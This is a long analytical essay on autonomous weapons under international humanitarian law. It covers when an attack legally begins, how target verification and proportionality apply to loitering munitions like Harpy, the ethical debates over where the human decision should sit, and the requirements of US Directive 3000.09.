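| The machine identifies or selects a target | 14:10 | No |
| The weapon releases force | About 14:11 | No |

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) places the start of an attack at activation, defined as the point when the weapon no longer needs human intervention to select and engage targets. The ICRC supports this with the treaty rules on mines, several of which regulate laying a mine much as other rules regulate an attack. Case Matrix Network's guide to evidence of international crimes also lists placing mines as one way to show that someone directed an attack.

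Sari reports that Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, found that when an attack begins depends on the test used. The comparison with mines fits if the test is the triggering act. If the test is direct danger to a person or object, the attack could begin when the weapon is activated, when the person or object is identified as a possible target, or when they are selected for a strike. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac also left open how long a legal assessment remains valid after activation.

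Diego Mauri, whom Sari also cites, prefers to say that an attack begins with the release of force against a selected target. This works well for a ship's gun but is awkward for Harpy, where the weapon and the warhead are the same object, because "release" could mean either the start of the dive or the explosion.

The crew must check the target even if the attack legally begins later, because Article 57 also binds people who *plan* an attack. Anyone who sends a Harpy to look for radars is planning one, whether it begins at noon or at 14:10. But the start time affects what they can know when they make the assessment, and whether several strikes count as one attack.

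Counting ten strikes as one attack could let a commander weigh the harm from one bad strike against the benefits of nine good ones. The ICRC guards against this by treating each strike as a separate attack, even though all begin with the same activation. It lets a commander consider a wider military advantage only if the strikes belong together, for example because they all hit parts of one air-defence network. On the strictest reading, every firing is an attack that needs its own human assessment. Jonathan Kwik, another lawyer quoted by Sari, thinks this reading would essentially rule out autonomous weapons.

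On the ICRC's view, the legal attack in the example begins at noon, more than two hours before the point of strike initiation.

### Why the ICRC wants every possible strike assessed at activation

The ICRC reasons roughly as follows:

1. People must determine whether an attack is lawful, and they can't hand that determination to a machine.
2. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and engages targets without human intervention. The user doesn't choose, and probably doesn't know, exactly what it will hit, or where and when.
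3. People therefore have to make their legal assessments by the time they activate it.
4. Since they don't know which strike will happen, they must make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for changes that they could reasonably foresee.

The premise about human judgement is easiest to accept when the target is a person. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The civilian is a lawful target during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but remains protected if the aim is to sell the weapons for personal gain. A camera might record the same thing in both cases. A white flag is also ambiguous, since Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

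Assessing every possible strike is realistic only if few strikes are possible. This is why the ICRC still wants the ban on targeting people and the limits on time, area and the presence of civilians that it called for in 2021. It also wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. The ICRC says it later repeated its proposals on people and military objects to the Geneva group.

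The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against, say, troop carriers if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or if the user doesn't know what else might trigger it. By that standard, the operator in the 64-vehicle example couldn't lawfully launch if they knew that about one match in four would be wrong, or if they had no idea how much traffic there was.

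The argument's weakest step is from the second premise to the third. A weapon that can act alone after activation doesn't always have to, and the ICRC itself wants designers to let users monitor these weapons and deactivate them in time. It also says that attackers must keep collecting information during an attack as far as feasible, and that instructions given in advance aren't enough. A person with a working link to the weapon can therefore still reassess the strike after activation. The third premise is much harder to reject for a weapon without a link.

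### Can anyone verify a target that nobody has found?

Sari replies that the duty concerns the particular person or object the weapon will hit. Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and courts have also looked at individual targets. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, for example, refused to judge a series of attacks by the general character of the zones where they took place. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari points out that someone can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether an object detected by a sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

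When a crew launches a searching munition, they have no particular object to verify. Sari concludes that they can't complete their duty to verify at activation, and that the weapon has to do some of the verification later. If humans had to make every legal determination before launch, no weapon that picks its own targets could be lawful. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti roughly accept that such weapons are unlawful, but the ICRC and most states do not.

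This argument is strong, but it goes too far in saying that people can't verify a target before they know which object it will be. They can if they have checked every object it could be. Suppose Harpy's search area contains only two radars, both on bare hills, and the crew has good recent intelligence that both belong to the enemy. Whichever one Harpy hits, the crew has already verified it. Something could still change during the flight, but the same is true when a pilot picks out one radar and fires a missile at it. The ICRC's limits are meant to create these conditions.

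But such conditions will often be missing. One of Harpy's main attractions is that crews can use it without knowing where the radars are. Sari's argument becomes more convincing as the area gets larger and less familiar.

Sari also accuses the ICRC of contradicting itself. The Lieber Institute quotes the ICRC's warning that classifying objects in advance "would negate the obligation to continually validate" the target. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the ICRC partly exempts objects that are military by nature from this warning, and these are the only objects against which it would allow autonomous weapons.

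The larger dispute is whether a machine may do any of this legal work. Sari argues that nothing in Article 57 reserves it for people, and notes that the French phrase for "those who plan or decide" isn't limited to natural persons. That seems weak evidence, since negotiators in the 1970s were very unlikely to be thinking of software. Marco Sassòli, a specialist in the law of war, makes a better argument. According to Sari, Sassòli accepts that the rules address humans, but thinks planners may be far from the attack in time and place if they set the weapon's parameters and make sure it has the information it needs to apply them.

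A harder objection, from Damian Copeland, is that some rules refer to "doubt", which seems to mean something that happens in a human mind. Sari replies that a weapon can apply such a rule by holding its fire whenever its confidence score for a match is too low. This works only if the score falls when it should. Image-recognition software can give a high confidence score to an object unlike anything in its training data, and a human operator might be the only one to notice that something looks odd.

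The Geneva draft calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which could mean that a human must do the assessment or only that a human must be accountable for it.

### The four parts of verifying a target

Sari divides verification into four elements. Attackers have to gather information about a possible target and test how reliable it is. They then decide whether the law allows them to attack that kind of person or object (legal characterization). Finally, they confirm that the object they are about to hit is the one they have assessed, which Sari calls individuation.

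When a pilot locks a drone onto a truck, people can complete all four elements before the handover. With Harpy and the wider use of SPICE-250 that Sari imagines, people and the weapon share them:

| Element | Harpy | SPICE-250 in the wider use |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the library of enemy signals, and Harpy detects signals in the area | People build the target profiles, and the bomb searches the area with its camera |
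| Testing reliability | People decide how good a match must be, and Harpy compares each signal with the library | People set the required certainty, and the bomb compares each image with features it has learned |
| Legal characterization | People classify enemy air-defence radars as military objectives before launch | People classify types of vehicle before launch |
| Individuation | Harpy matches one particular radar | The bomb picks one particular vehicle and tracks it until impact |

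The two weapons differ more than the table suggests, because Harpy only has to match a signal while the bomb has to identify its target by appearance. The law may treat a wrecked gun differently from a working one that looks the same, since destroying a wreck may bring no military advantage. Classifying a gun as working is a technical task, but the result may also determine whether the strike is legal. Sari uses this overlap of fact and law to argue against the ICRC's position that machines may do technical tasks but not determine whether an attack is lawful.

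A further problem arises if the software adjusts its own target profiles, which Sari says would blur the line between applying a legal classification and making a new one. If engineers let a profile for self-propelled guns change in flight, for example, it might gradually come to include tractors. The weapon would then be using a different category from the one the commander approved before launch.

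Semi-autonomous weapons can also perform individuation. In the earlier example, the pilot had verified the right truck before it passed behind trees, but without a link, only the tracker could check that the same truck came out. The difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is therefore smaller in practice than in the definitions, particularly on a busy road.

### What happens to proportionality

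Verification establishes only that the target is lawful. Harpy could correctly identify a radar beside a clinic, and the strike could still be illegal because of the harm to patients. The proportionality rule requires attackers to compare the civilian harm they expect with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

Sari argues that nobody can assess proportionality without knowing the actual target and its surroundings, so if the weapon selects the target, the assessment has to come after activation. Daniele Amoroso, whom Sari cites, similarly thinks that planners can settle proportionality in advance only for weapons that attack planned targets and don't loiter.

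An invented example shows where the ICRC and Sari differ. Suppose there are four enemy radars in Harpy's search area. Three stand in empty fields, but a strike on the fourth would probably kill 12 people in a clinic, which the commander considers excessive. If Harpy is equally likely to hit any of the four, the average number of deaths per launch is:

*¼ × 12 + ¾ × 0 = 3*

Under the ICRC's position, each possible strike has to be lawful by itself, so a commander cannot treat the launch as one attack and accept an average of three deaths to destroy a radar. The commander must draw the search area to exclude the fourth radar, or not launch.

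On Sari's view, the assessment has to wait until Harpy has selected a radar. Strikes on three of the radars would then be acceptable, but a strike on the fourth would not. The commander could launch against all four only if someone or something could stop the strike on the fourth. Harpy can't, because the radar's signal carries no information about the clinic. Without a link, the commander has to leave the fourth radar out of the search area, so for a weapon as simple as Harpy, the two theories lead to the same order.

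Sari's view of the timing is also hard to reconcile with Article 57, which requires planners to refrain from "deciding to launch" an attack they expect to cause excessive harm. If the proportionality rule didn't apply until a weapon had selected its target, a commander could send ten munitions into a crowded city without first having to consider proportionality. Sari avoids this result by insisting that planners remain responsible for ensuring the strikes comply. It would be simpler to apply the rule twice, once to everything the commander can foresee at launch and again to the particular target, if a person or system can assess it.

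The military advantage of a strike can also change while the munition is in flight. Destroying a radar that threatens an air raid at three o'clock may be worth much less at four, when the aircraft are back at base. A munition with no link can't receive word that the raid has ended or that the commander has called it off.

### Ask a person, automate the judgement or break off

Sari sees three ways to deal with the duties that remain after activation. A weapon could return control to a person, make the judgement itself, or break off the attack whenever it might harm civilians.

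To return control to an operator, the munition would send its picture and wait for an answer. The Lieber Institute calls this "operationally self-defeating" because it slows the attack. That objection is fair for a defence against incoming missiles, or where jamming is heavy. But many targets don't need to be struck immediately. If an operator needs 6 seconds to look at a radar that has been transmitting for several minutes, the delay makes very little difference.

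Requiring a person to confirm the target before the munition can strike also makes it work as a semi-autonomous weapon under the American definition. The legal problem disappears largely because the weapon no longer acts alone. But the operator's approval doesn't guarantee that the target is the right one. Renato Wolf points out that AI systems that only propose targets may still contribute to attacks on civilians by mistake.

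An army might reply that it can't feasibly ask anyone because its munitions have no link. Sari accepts that, other things being equal, people must take part if they can verify a target more reliably than the machine. But if the delay would destroy the military advantage, Sari would let a sufficiently reliable weapon perform all four elements of verification. On its own, this could reward an army for buying munitions that nobody can call back. The ICRC closes this loophole better by saying that using an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse a failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a munition with a link was available and could have reduced civilian harm, the commander may have had to use it.

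Automating the judgement would avoid the delay, but Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI can't make the judgements that proportionality requires. Some of the difficulty is in getting the necessary information, which has little to do with how intelligent the software is. To compare harm with advantage, the weapon would need data on how many people are in a building its sensors view only from above, and on how much the commander needs this radar destroyed right now. The ICRC adds that attackers must consider foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects of damaging critical infrastructure in a city, but a munition's camera can't show which hospital a power line supplies.

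A commander could simplify the task by setting a limit in advance, for example no more than one expected civilian death per radar. The software would then only have to estimate the harm and compare it with the limit. A human would still decide how much harm is acceptable, but the limit could be badly out of date by the time of the strike. Using a number might also make a rough estimate look more exact than it is. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* traces such "quantification logics" from the Vietnam War to today's AI, and argues for a fuller understanding of civilian harm. Automation is more promising for verification, at least for targets as distinctive as Harpy's.

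A weapon that breaks off its attack when civilians may be harmed doesn't have to weigh that harm against the military advantage. This is the least technically demanding of the three approaches, but Sari warns that it would severely limit what the weapon could do. The proportionality rule protects civilian property as well as people, so the weapon would also have to break off near houses or parked cars, and might hardly ever strike in a town.

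Breaking off isn't entirely safe either. If the software detects nearby civilians 90 per cent of the time, it will still go ahead with about 2 of every 20 strikes that would endanger them. As with the truck in the cyclist example, nearby soldiers would also cause it to break off, so the enemy could protect a radar just by keeping its crew outside.

It would probably be best to have the munition break off by default if it detected people or civilian buildings near the target, but first show the picture to an operator if it still had a link. The operator might recognise the people as soldiers and approve the strike. The army would lose some lawful targets when nobody answered. The crew would still have to check the search area before launch, because the munition might fail to detect the clinic.

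## The arguments over where the decision should sit

The law of war specifies what attackers must check but leaves them some freedom over when a person makes the last decision. Philosophers, engineers and soldiers disagree about how to use that freedom. Some want a person to decide as close to impact as possible. Others think that jamming and speed force people to decide earlier, or that a machine would choose better.

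### Do we owe the person killed a human judgement?

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, wants a human decision in every use of lethal force. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing in war is legitimate only if someone has considered whether it is justified in the case at hand.
2. This takes interpretation, because the law of war isn't a sorting rule that puts everyone into the right category.
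3. A commander can pass the duty to another responsible human, but not to a machine, because a machine can't be responsible.
4. A human must therefore make an informed decision about the lives at stake each time.

Asaro compares the decision to strike with a trial. He argues that software should not replace a judge, however well it performs, because a defendant has a right to appeal to human understanding.

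Devitt retells a story that supports the premise about interpretation. In Afghanistan, a young girl herding goats circled the American soldier Paul Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. An autonomous weapon might lawfully have attacked her, but nobody on the team did. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether they should, according to Summers (2026) in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*.

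Christof Heyns, the UN's former special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a machine "cannot fathom the significance of the killing or maiming of a human being" (quoted in Lawfare). But according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018), his claim that killing by machine violates dignity was about law enforcement. A police officer normally needs a reason to shoot a particular person, whereas soldiers may attack enemy fighters simply for being enemy fighters. Anyone who applies Heyns's argument to war has to explain why we owe a soldier the same individual attention as a suspect.

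Artillery complicates the dignity argument against autonomous weapons. Gunners who shell a trench usually haven't seen the people in it, and few people think this wrongs those soldiers in some special way. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, argues that the moral difference between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory. Even Sharkey (2018), a critic of autonomous weapons, accepts that other weapons also compromise dignity and advises against relying on dignity alone.

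Asaro asks for a decision about the lives at stake, which needn't mean a separate decision for each person, so gunners who choose to attack the soldiers in a particular trench have made one. By the same reasoning, so has a crew that sends a searching munition to that trench, knowing that only soldiers are there. Read this way, his principle rules out launching without knowing who is in the area, but it doesn't always rule out deciding before the munition finds a target.

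*Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016), the article that prompted the reply, traces the disagreement to whether the robot or the commander does the killing. If the robot kills, nobody has shown the victim the respect that one human owes another. If the commander kills with the robot, any disrespect depends on what people conventionally take such a death to express. Sparrow thinks this is still enough to justify a ban, but it seems a weak basis for settling when the human decision should be made, because conventions change.

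Weapons with two modes, such as Mini Harpy, also pose a practical difficulty. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) points out that when such a weapon kills someone, only the person who set the switch knows whether it violated the victim's dignity. The article grants that a hidden violation is still a violation, but nobody else could detect it without a record of the setting.

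### Who answers for the death?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would cost too much. Sparrow then looks for someone to put on trial:

1. In a just war, someone must be answerable for each death. We owe enemies and their families at least that.
2. The programmers aren't answerable if they warned buyers of the risk, or if the weapon has learned to act in ways they couldn't predict.
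3. The commander isn't answerable for a choice that the weapon made and the orders didn't determine.
4. The machine isn't answerable either, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be held responsible for what they do.

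Most critics dispute the premise that commanders can't fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Officers already answer for shells that land off target, because they accepted that risk when they gave the order to fire. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon's actions. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, which a person of high enough standing would accept in advance.

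If someone accepts responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does, the family of a man it kills will know who is responsible, but Sparrow thinks they are also entitled to know why he died. The person who accepted responsibility could explain the launch, but perhaps not why the weapon picked that man. Schulzke's approach works better when officers know the risks. A commander who launches a munition knowing that one in four of its target matches will be wrong is plainly responsible for those errors.

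Sparrow's argument also covers fewer weapons than people often assume. He says fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons, so his argument does not apply to a Ukrainian drone locked onto a truck. But he objects to anti-personnel mines because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. The same objection applies to a simple munition sent to search a road with unknown traffic.

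Moving the decision later doesn't always help. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who relies on software to label nearby aircraft as friends or enemies, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible if a label is wrong. The Patriot crew whose system displayed a British Tornado as an incoming missile were in much the same position.

### Does a later decision mean a better one?

A strike that was right when ordered can be wrong by the time the weapon hits, for example if a cyclist has stopped beside the targeted truck. People who argue for deciding late assume that the facts at impact matter most, that these facts can change after an early decision, and that a person who looks later will judge them better. Brian Burridge, a senior British air commander whom Asaro quotes, expected the human at the end of the delivery chain to make the last assessment of proportionality.

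The assumption that later judgements are better is the easiest to question. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that people who decide in real time have more information but may not have time to think it through, while people who decide beforehand have time but must guess at the situation. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance, then letting people adjust them at the last minute.

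In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a late decision that went wrong under fairly good conditions. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

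Ramos's case is good evidence that a late human decision isn't enough, because he had fresh reports from people who could see the ground and still got it wrong. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, which meets Sparrow's demand that someone answer for the harm but didn't prevent the men from being wounded.

Ramos concludes that humans should keep the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he thinks telling these apart takes judgement that AI lacks. He would accept autonomous weapons in less cluttered places, such as the open ocean. He also suggests that software able to flag contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. But he says every input pointed the same way, so it isn't clear what contradiction the software could have found, and a machine acting on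 the same reports might well have fired too.

We can't tell from one firefight whether people or machines make fewer mistakes. We would need to compare many similar decisions by both, including correct ones, which people rarely write about. Ramos's men were also firing guns, whose bullets arrive almost at once, so we can learn little from their mistake about what can change during a munition's 20-minute flight.

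### Would a machine make fewer mistakes?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that human mistakes in war are a reason to hand over more of the decision. As Sparrow's 2016 article presents it, his case has three parts:

1. The fair comparison is with how soldiers actually behave, not how they ought to.
2. Machines may eventually do better. They feel no fear or anger, could have better sensors and combine information faster, and can take risks to be sure of a target that we wouldn't ask of a soldier.
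3. If machines obey the rules of war better than soldiers do, it is ethical to let them choose targets.

The point about risk is especially convincing for munitions. The Patriot crew fired partly because they thought a missile was about to hit them. A loitering munition will destroy itself anyway, so it can wait for a better view until its fuel runs low.

Sparrow doubts that machines will do better in most settings. They would have to distinguish a rifle from a folded umbrella, and a working tank from an old one in a playground. Image recognition has improved a lot since 2016. That should help with the umbrella but less with the old tank, which may look just like a working one. Like Ramos, Sparrow thinks the task is easier in restricted settings.

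Asaro disputes the idea that software should make the decision if it performs better than soldiers. If software could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, he writes, armies should use it to advise soldiers, who would still decide. He adds that operating weapons remotely already spares people much of the fear that leads to mistakes, without automating the decision.

However, the experiments on human approval suggest that people sometimes follow bad advice and sometimes reject good advice, so a human with an excellent adviser may do worse than the adviser alone. Asaro would probably accept some extra mistakes for the sake of human judgement. Arkin's supporters can fairly ask how many, since civilians would suffer the consequences.

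Both sides can also cite machines' lack of emotion. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* suggests that dehumanising war may not be so bad if it removes the anger and desire for revenge behind many war crimes. But *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that these weapons also dehumanise the people who use them, because authorisation and routine weaken moral restraint. An officer who approves a hundred searches a week may stop thinking about whom they might kill, even if the machine rarely makes mistakes.

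### What jamming and speed really require

Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons but clearly explains why militaries want them. Enemies can jam radio links or attack the satellites that carry them. Submarines must stay silent to avoid detection, which practically rules out steering an underwater weapon from afar in combat. A weapon that needs an operator's reply will fail in these conditions, so people have to make their last decision before contact ends.

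The argument from jamming is correct, but it supports less autonomy than the people who make it sometimes claim. Ukrainian pilots already deal with jammers by locking on to targets from outside the jammers' range. A person can still decide until jamming cuts the link, which may be long after launch. Jamming justifies making the last human decision at launch only if the link will fail almost immediately or never existed. Even then, a person can choose the target before launching the weapon.

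The argument from speed has a similar structure. Some attacks arrive faster than people can assess them, and defenders who wait may die, so they have to decide in advance how their weapons will respond. Suppose six missiles are 20 kilometres from a ship and flying at 1,000 metres per second:

*20,000 m ÷ 1,000 m/s = 20 seconds*

An operator who needs 6 seconds for each missile can assess only three before the others hit, even if the ship's defences respond instantly. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that a swarm may contain too many machines for people to steer one by one.

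Attackers often have more time than defenders, because they could strike many of their targets a few seconds later, and this weakens the argument for speed. Summers treats automated air defences as a narrow exception, in which people set the limits beforehand and the system acts only within them. Sparrow fears that the exception will spread, because once one country fields weapons that strike without a human decision, its rivals will have a strong incentive to copy it. That is a good prediction of what armies will want, but it doesn't show that every attack needs such speed.

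### When can someone decide in advance?

If people have to decide early, it matters whether that decision can cover what the weapon does later. Van Diggelen and colleagues think it can for a guided torpedo, because humans make the moral decision before the torpedo leaves the ship and the torpedo only carries it out. Summers says the same of fire-and-forget munitions.

Van Diggelen and colleagues then describe two harder cases: a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. They conclude that there is no clear boundary between carrying out a decision and making one, and that experts must judge whether a machine has any freedom to interpret its orders.

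The view fails in two ways. The vessel's orders leave too much open, because someone has to work out what "threat" means when a fishing boat comes too close. The mine's orders are more precise, but its users may have misjudged which ships will pass. The torpedo avoids the first problem but can still have the second. At 50 knots, it takes nearly six and a half minutes to travel 10 kilometres, long enough for the target's crew to surrender. As with a soldier who surrenders to a drone that has lost its link, nobody would have decided to attack them after they gave up.

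An advance decision therefore seems to cover a strike only if the weapon can apply the order without interpreting it and the situation at impact is one the person considered beforehand. The second condition may hold for hours on a nearly empty sea, but for less than a minute in a village street.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes making such decisions more carefully through "advance control directives". Before a system goes out of contact, commanders, lawyers and technical experts would decide what it may do. They would rehearse its behaviour in simulation, slowing down fast operations and speeding up slow ones so that people could follow them. The model is the advance care directive, in which patients record the medical treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

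Devitt acknowledges evidence that these medical plans often don't lead to the outcomes people intended, partly because a dying patient's condition can change quickly. She replies that people can limit a machine's actions more tightly than they can limit an illness. But relatives and doctors at the bedside can interpret a patient's plan when something unexpected happens, and nobody can do the same for a munition without a communications link. The patient is also deciding about their own body, while people near a target haven't agreed to the commander's directive. An approach that rests partly on consent in medicine therefore needs another justification in war.

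### Should command replace control?

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) builds on Devitt's term but bases it on "mission command", in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how. It proposes "meaningful human command" as a replacement for "meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners and diplomats have used for years. The paper argues that control means direct oversight with a chance to intervene, but that jamming can prevent such oversight and that relying on it gives up the speed that makes autonomous machines useful. Armies already hold commanders responsible for subordinates they don't supervise constantly, so the paper argues that armies could treat machines the same way.

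The main example from Hepworth and colleagues is a fictional rescue, which they present as mission command working well. A commander sends a driverless vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital and orders it to report back, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle can't get its message through and takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once the news arrives.

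Approval after the fact is probably enough for a rescue, but a limit on attacks that lapses when communications fail offers no protection while nobody can intervene. Suppose a munition must request approval before attacking a truck that has moved more than 500 metres. If it loses its link and attacks anyway because that fits the commander's intent, later approval does not help someone who was standing next to the truck.

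Asaro's objection that commanders can pass their duties only to someone responsible also applies to the comparison with human subordinates. A lieutenant can refuse an unlawful order or realise that the colonel did not foresee the situation. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines, but they think a commander's confidence in a well-tested machine can be enough.

Control doesn't require constant supervision. Van Diggelen and colleagues include decisions made beforehand in their account of meaningful human control. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that people should establish such control by various means and at different stages of development and use. These broader accounts of control already include most of what makes command attractive. "Command" is still a helpful word for the duty to set a weapon's limits, but those limits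 should remain binding when the communications link fails.

### Where each argument puts the decision

DiNapoli thinks it is a mistake to look for a human's place in "the loop", because the answer depends on where someone draws it. Drivers using adaptive cruise control are in the loop if it includes switching the system on, but only on the loop if it covers just the car's speed and distance. Several of the arguments about weapons likewise imply conditions that a decision has to meet instead of a fixed moment:

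| Argument | Where the last human decision should come |
|---|---|
| The person killed is owed a human judgement | Once someone knows who is likely to die, which may be before launch |
| Someone must answer for the death | No fixed point, but while a person can still foresee what the weapon might hit |
| Circumstances change | As close to impact as a person can still judge properly |
| Machines make fewer mistakes | No fixed point, since it depends on who does better at the particular task |
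| Jamming cuts the link | Before contact ends, which may be well after launch |
| Some attacks leave no time | Before the attack arrives, when people set the defence's limits |
| People can decide in advance | At any point, if the order needs no interpretation and the situation stays within what they considered |
| Command should replace control | When the commander sets the limits, and again whenever the weapon reaches one |

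Some of these demands can conflict in a single strike. Suppose a pilot wants to hit a military truck in a village street, with a jammer beside it. If the pilot locks on from outside the jammer's range, a human has judged the target, someone is answerable, and jamming won't stop the attack. But if the jammer has a 300-metre range, as in the earlier example, the drone spends its last 12 seconds out of contact, and nobody can react if a child runs into the street. The pilot could use a fibre-optic drone or wait until the truck leaves the village. Otherwise, the pilot has to decide whether those 12 seconds are an acceptable risk.

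## What military rules and clearance procedures require now

Defence ministries and commanders also help decide whether the pilot may accept the risk of 12 seconds out of contact to hit a truck beside a jammer. Ministries make rules about which weapons their crews may use, and commanders use set phrases to tell crews when they may fire. American and British policy both call for human judgement or involvement, but neither clearly requires a person to approve each strike. The older clearance procedures for aircraft and air-defence crews specify much more precisely who decides what, and when.

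### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense must design its weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says the Department does not also require a human in the loop, although many people, including some senior defence officials, believe it does. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the Directive in 2023, and says the office left out the words "human in the loop" on purpose.

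Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target where communications don't work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then searches for a target. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz thinks this still involves enough human judgement, because accountable people made both decisions, as they do with today's radar-guided missiles.

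In a harder example, a commander approves an uncrewed aircraft for a mission to attack enemy bombers, and it launches missiles at any it identifies. The commander is responsible for the attacks, but the last human decision may come before takeoff. Horowitz is more cautious about an autonomous tank, which would meet a much wider variety of targets and situations and would probably need a lot of human oversight.

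The Department has never defined "appropriate". According to Tan, American diplomats said in 2016 that the term was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023, Watts calls it an "ambiguous and possibly elastic standard".

No single moment of decision would suit both a ship's gun firing at missiles and a drone flying into a village. But a drone pilot can't use a phrase that fits both cases to judge whether 12 seconds is too long. For that judgment, the pilot has to rely on the law of war and the rules of engagement, which the Directive also requires people to follow when they authorise or operate these weapons.

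### Two senior reviews and four exemptions

The Department requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development begins and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Research and prototyping can start without either approval.

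Four kinds of weapon don't need these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks;
- autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and that defend uncrewed vehicles or ships;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

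The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that attack equipment, so a gun that selects people as targets would need approval.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a "specific target group." A munition's developers can avoid the senior reviews if it attacks only the six trucks an operator has picked out, but probably not if it may attack any truck that crosses a bridge that night. The Department wants officials to document why a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before it enters service.

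Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original Directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023 and isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks. It is odd that the rule is looser for an uncrewed boat than for a crewed ship, whose gun may have to fire by itself to save the crew.

An approved weapon needs two new reviews if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures go beyond what officials approved. This would matter for a munition first trained to find radars and later trained to find trucks. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. A legislative text in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would add a duty to report such waivers.

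The Directive covers only weapon systems, so it may not apply to software that recommends targets to people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Without that change, a crew might approve every strike by a semi-autonomous munition while relying on a target list that no senior official has reviewed.

Forces can be stricter than the policy requires. Tan describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said an operator still had to make the final decision on whether to attack.

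### Finish within the limits, stop or ask

The most useful rule for the handover requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attack within a time, an area and any other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre concludes that the Department can no longer field autonomous weapons without limits on both time and area.

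Suppose a crew launches a munition at a truck and limits the attack to 20 minutes and an area 3 kilometres across. After 12 minutes the truck drives out of the area. If the munition has a working link, it can send the crew a picture so they can decide whether it should follow. Without a link, it has to abandon the attack. Under the rule, the operator's last decision therefore expires when its conditions no longer hold, which is a much clearer requirement than "appropriate" judgement.

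But the rule doesn't set a maximum time or area. A commander could allow nine hours and an area 100 kilometres across, and the munition would still comply if it stayed within those limits. "Sufficient confidence" is also a softer requirement than the 2012 one, under which testing had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way.

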